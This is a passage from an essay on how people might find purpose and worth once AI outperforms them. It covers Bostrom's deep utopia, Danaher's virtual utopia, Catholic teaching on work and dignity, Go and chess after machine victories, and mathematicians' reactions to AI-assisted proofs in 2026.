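Keynes's evidence for dreading leisure is weaker. He pointed to the idle rich, most of whom he thought had failed to live well, and to the bored wives of well-to-do men. Those women had lost their household tasks in a society that kept them out of most professions, so exclusion, not leisure, may have caused their boredom. He also thought the rich had failed because they had no "associations or duties or ties", which people with free time could still have.

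### When effort is unnecessary too

Keynes expected people to enjoy doing small tasks for themselves. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom imagines a world in which even those tasks are pointless. He supposes that people develop superintelligence safely and use it well, reaching a "post-instrumental" condition in which no practical purpose requires human effort.

Hammerton (2024) reviews Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia*, which distinguishes two kinds of redundancy. In shallow redundancy, people lose their jobs but still have to exercise to get fit and study to learn. Bostrom thinks they could cope by developing a culture of leisure, with an education that prepares children for hobbies, conversation, art and sport. In deep redundancy, tiny robots keep people fit while they sleep, and machines write knowledge directly into their brains. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work*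 adds that Bostrom expects machines to become better than parents at looking after children.

Some good things, such as pleasure, would need no effort. Bostrom takes pleasure more seriously than most philosophers do, and he would combine it with the appreciation of beauty and truth. People could also give themselves artificial purposes, as golfers do. A golfer wants to get the ball into the hole, but only by hitting it with a club, so a machine that dropped it in would not help her.

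Bostrom thinks some natural purposes would also survive, because people want certain things from particular people. A robot cannot keep up a family's tradition if the tradition requires the family to take part. He expects such reasons, along with honouring ancestors and giving one's life a beautiful shape, to matter more once urgent problems are gone. He calls them "quiet values" and compares them to stars, which are there all day but become visible only after sunset.

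In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander finds some of these purposes gimmicky. One person could promise to be miserable unless a friend climbed Everest, which would give the friend a reason to climb it. But a purpose invented to keep a friend busy is a poor substitute for being useful.

The objection does not cover every case. A bride who wants her father to give a speech would want it even if he had plenty to do, and a better speech from a machine would not satisfy her. This kind of purpose requires people to go on wanting each other's company and attention. Bostrom accepts that artificial companions may become more appealing than human friends. One of Greenberg's friends still prefers discussing her problems with him to asking an AI, but she no longer feels that way about all her friends.

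The philosopher Thaddeus Metz argues that a meaningful life has to produce something of value, which people in a deep utopia could hardly do. Bostrom replies that loving and appreciating what is good might be enough. He also suggests that great happiness could make up for less meaning, but Hammerton points out that Bostrom does not say how to weigh one against the other. Without a way to do that, a person cannot tell whether deep utopia would be better than an ordinary life.

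People might also change what they want. Arena Magazine's *a solved world* objects that humans who lived to see a world like that would not keep the desires they evolved on the savanna. Someone who could edit her own mind could remove the wish to be useful. That would end her distress at not being useful, but a person who now values being useful has reason to see the change as a loss.

### Games instead of jobs

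In *Automation and Utopia*, Danaher (2019) argues that work is bad for most people most of the time, even if they do not realise it, and that we should hasten its end. Kamerāde's results compare having a job with not having one in a society that expects people to work, so they do not necessarily contradict him.

He worries more about automation in the rest of life. Machines can take away people's achievements, make the world harder to understand, monopolise their attention and manipulate them. They can also turn people into what he calls moral patients, who receive benefits but no longer bring about change themselves.

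Danaher considers two remedies. People could become cyborgs, joining their bodies to machines to stay useful. The Dublin Review of Books reports that he rejects this partly because people would become too dependent on technology and would still have to spend their lives working. He prefers a "virtual utopia" in which people devote themselves to games and other pursuits inside artificial worlds. He argues that much of what people call reality is already virtual in some sense. Money, for example, has value only because people treat it as valuable.

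A game can involve real skill, friendship and courage, but Danaher's remedy worsens one of the dangers he identifies. People who spend their lives in virtual worlds depend completely on whoever runs those worlds. They also have even less influence on anything outside them, so they would be passive as citizens however active they were as players. His plan is safest if some people stay outside and keep control of the machines, but those people would be doing the most important job left.

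The Vatican objects to retreating into artificial worlds and asks people to engage with reality, especially by consoling those who suffer. A successful utopia would have fewer poor and sick people to help, which weakens the objection, but people would presumably still grieve.

### Worth without ability

The Vatican also holds that a person's worth comes from being created in the image of God and does not depend on skill, intelligence or success. On this view, an unconscious patient has the same dignity as her surgeon, and both would keep that dignity if a machine outperformed them.

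People who do not believe in God cannot accept this reasoning as it stands, but many share its conclusion. Few parents think a severely disabled child has a weaker right to life than a gifted one. If ability does not determine worth among humans, it is hard to see why people would be worth less because machines are more able than they are.

But the Vatican also calls work part of the meaning of life on earth and says that increasingly replacing it would harm humanity. In his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), Leo XIV writes that dignity is "neither acquired nor earned" (quoted in Piro, *Pope Leo's 'Magnifica humanitas'*). He also warns that a society with jobs for only a few would expose many people to "forced inactivity" and impoverish them as human beings (quoted in Common Dreams, *In First Encyclical, Pope Leo Warns Against Unrestrained AI*).

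The two positions are compatible, because a person can have full dignity and a bad life, as a prisoner in solitary confinement does. But this means dignity determines how others should treat a person but not how she should spend her days. The Church relies on work to answer that second question, and Catholic Stand's *Magnifica Humanitas* criticizes the encyclical for falling back on older teaching here. Protecting jobs would help a nurse whose patients want a human beside them. But a clerk who copied invoices only because the law stopped a machine from doing it would be more like the friend sent up Everest.

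### Go and chess after defeat

Go and chess players have already seen machines become better than them at their games. Lee Sedol, one of the greatest Go players, lost 4–1 to the program AlphaGo in 2016. He retired in 2019, aged 36, saying that even if he became the best player, there would be an entity he could not defeat. He had also quarrelled with the Korean players' association, so AI may not have been his only reason.

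Other professional Go players got better after programs stronger than any human appeared. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) used such a program to estimate the quality of 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. Besides making better moves overall, players made new moves more often, and these tended to be better than earlier new moves. Because the study used an AI to rate the moves, part of the improvement may come from players memorising openings that the programs often play, but people evidently still mastered the game after machines surpassed them.

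Chess remained popular too. Chess.com passed 100 million registered members in December 2022, 25 years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. The pandemic and the television series *The Queen's Gambit* helped the site grow, and many of its members rarely play. Still, there is no sign that people gave up chess because machines had won.

Alexander fears that sport would become dull if a computer could predict every result from the athletes' genes and training. Judging by chess, a machine that merely plays better than people probably would not have this effect, because spectators who can see a program's best move still do not know whether the player will find it. Tournament organisers do have to search players for hidden devices, since the contest is worth watching only if the players are not secretly using the program, and other artificial purposes may need similar policing.

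These games are also an unusually easy test. Nobody needed a chess move the way a patient needs a diagnosis, so stronger programs did not make players less useful. Very few players earned a living from the game. People could also go on playing each other without programs, even after teams of people and programs lost their advantage over programs alone. But it would be wrong for a doctor to refuse to use a better machine just because she enjoys making diagnoses herself.

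### Mathematicians and the proofs of 2026

Mathematics is a harder test, because mathematicians enjoy the work for its own sake but also believe they are discovering something nobody knew. In 2026 AI systems began to make such discoveries. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports that in May an OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture of Paul Erdős. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, with the help of Claude. Mathematicians have not yet accepted the proof. Nautilus' *From Solving to “Digesting”* reports that OpenAI has retracted some of the 722 papers it released in October because of mistakes.

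Some mathematicians feel they are losing what they lived for. Noahpinion's *The end of the age of heroes* quotes Kirwin Hampshire describing a "profound spiritual crisis". For him, learning mathematics is closely tied to discovery, and asking a machine for a proof would be like ordering a takeaway. Another student, Tasmin Chu, wants mathematicians to refuse to work with AI companies and to keep doing research as they do now. A refusal might protect the experience of discovery, but only if nearly everyone joined in, because a theorem is no longer new once someone else's machine has proved it.

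In July, Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, and announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. He expects that AI will very soon be far better than people at what professional mathematicians now do. Many of the more than 20 mathematicians whom Understanding AI interviewed that month were more hopeful and expected AI to go on helping them. They were a small group at the field's leading congress, and they spoke before the autumn's results.

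The hopeful accounts imagine different roles for people. Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* argues that people should become judges of which questions and answers matter. Alpöge's work was closer to directing research. According to Techno-Science's *After Claude’s breakthrough, will mathematicians change careers?*, he helped develop the strategy and guided the search, while Claude gradually produced arguments beyond his abilities. Both are partners' roles, and both could be temporary. Computers already propose conjectures, and nothing in these accounts rules out a machine learning which ones are interesting.

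Others see understanding as the real purpose of mathematics. Mint's *Zero-sum game?* quotes Benjamin Collas of Kyoto University, who considers shared understanding the true product and calls published theorems a "residue". In Nautilus, a mathematician with 45 years' experience wants colleagues to move from solving problems to "digesting" the solutions. *Is AI going to kill math?* cites William Thurston's remark that people want understanding, not a collection of answers.

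Understanding things for oneself is a more durable purpose, because a machine's understanding of a proof does not satisfy a person who wants to understand it herself. This purpose would disappear only if people stopped wanting to understand, or if machines could put understanding directly into their minds, as in Bostrom's deep utopia.

But it may also be very slow. Nautilus puts the Riemann proof at about 250,000 pages. A mathematician who read a page every ten minutes, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would finish it in about 21 years. A hundred readers could divide it and finish in under three months, but none of them would have read the whole argument. Somebody would have to find a shorter proof or explain the main ideas, and a machine might do that better too.

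Mint warns that universities may stop paying for this slow work. They have long rewarded mathematicians for publishing new proofs, which Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, expects to become abundant. Nautilus reports that AI can already solve many of the problems that doctoral students used to work on. A student can still study mathematics as a hobby, as amateurs play chess, but to make a living from it she needs someone to pay for her understanding. *Is AI going to kill math?* gives one reason to pay for it. If a machine reported that someone had tampered with an election, citizens would want to see the evidence and hear from people who could follow the reasoning.
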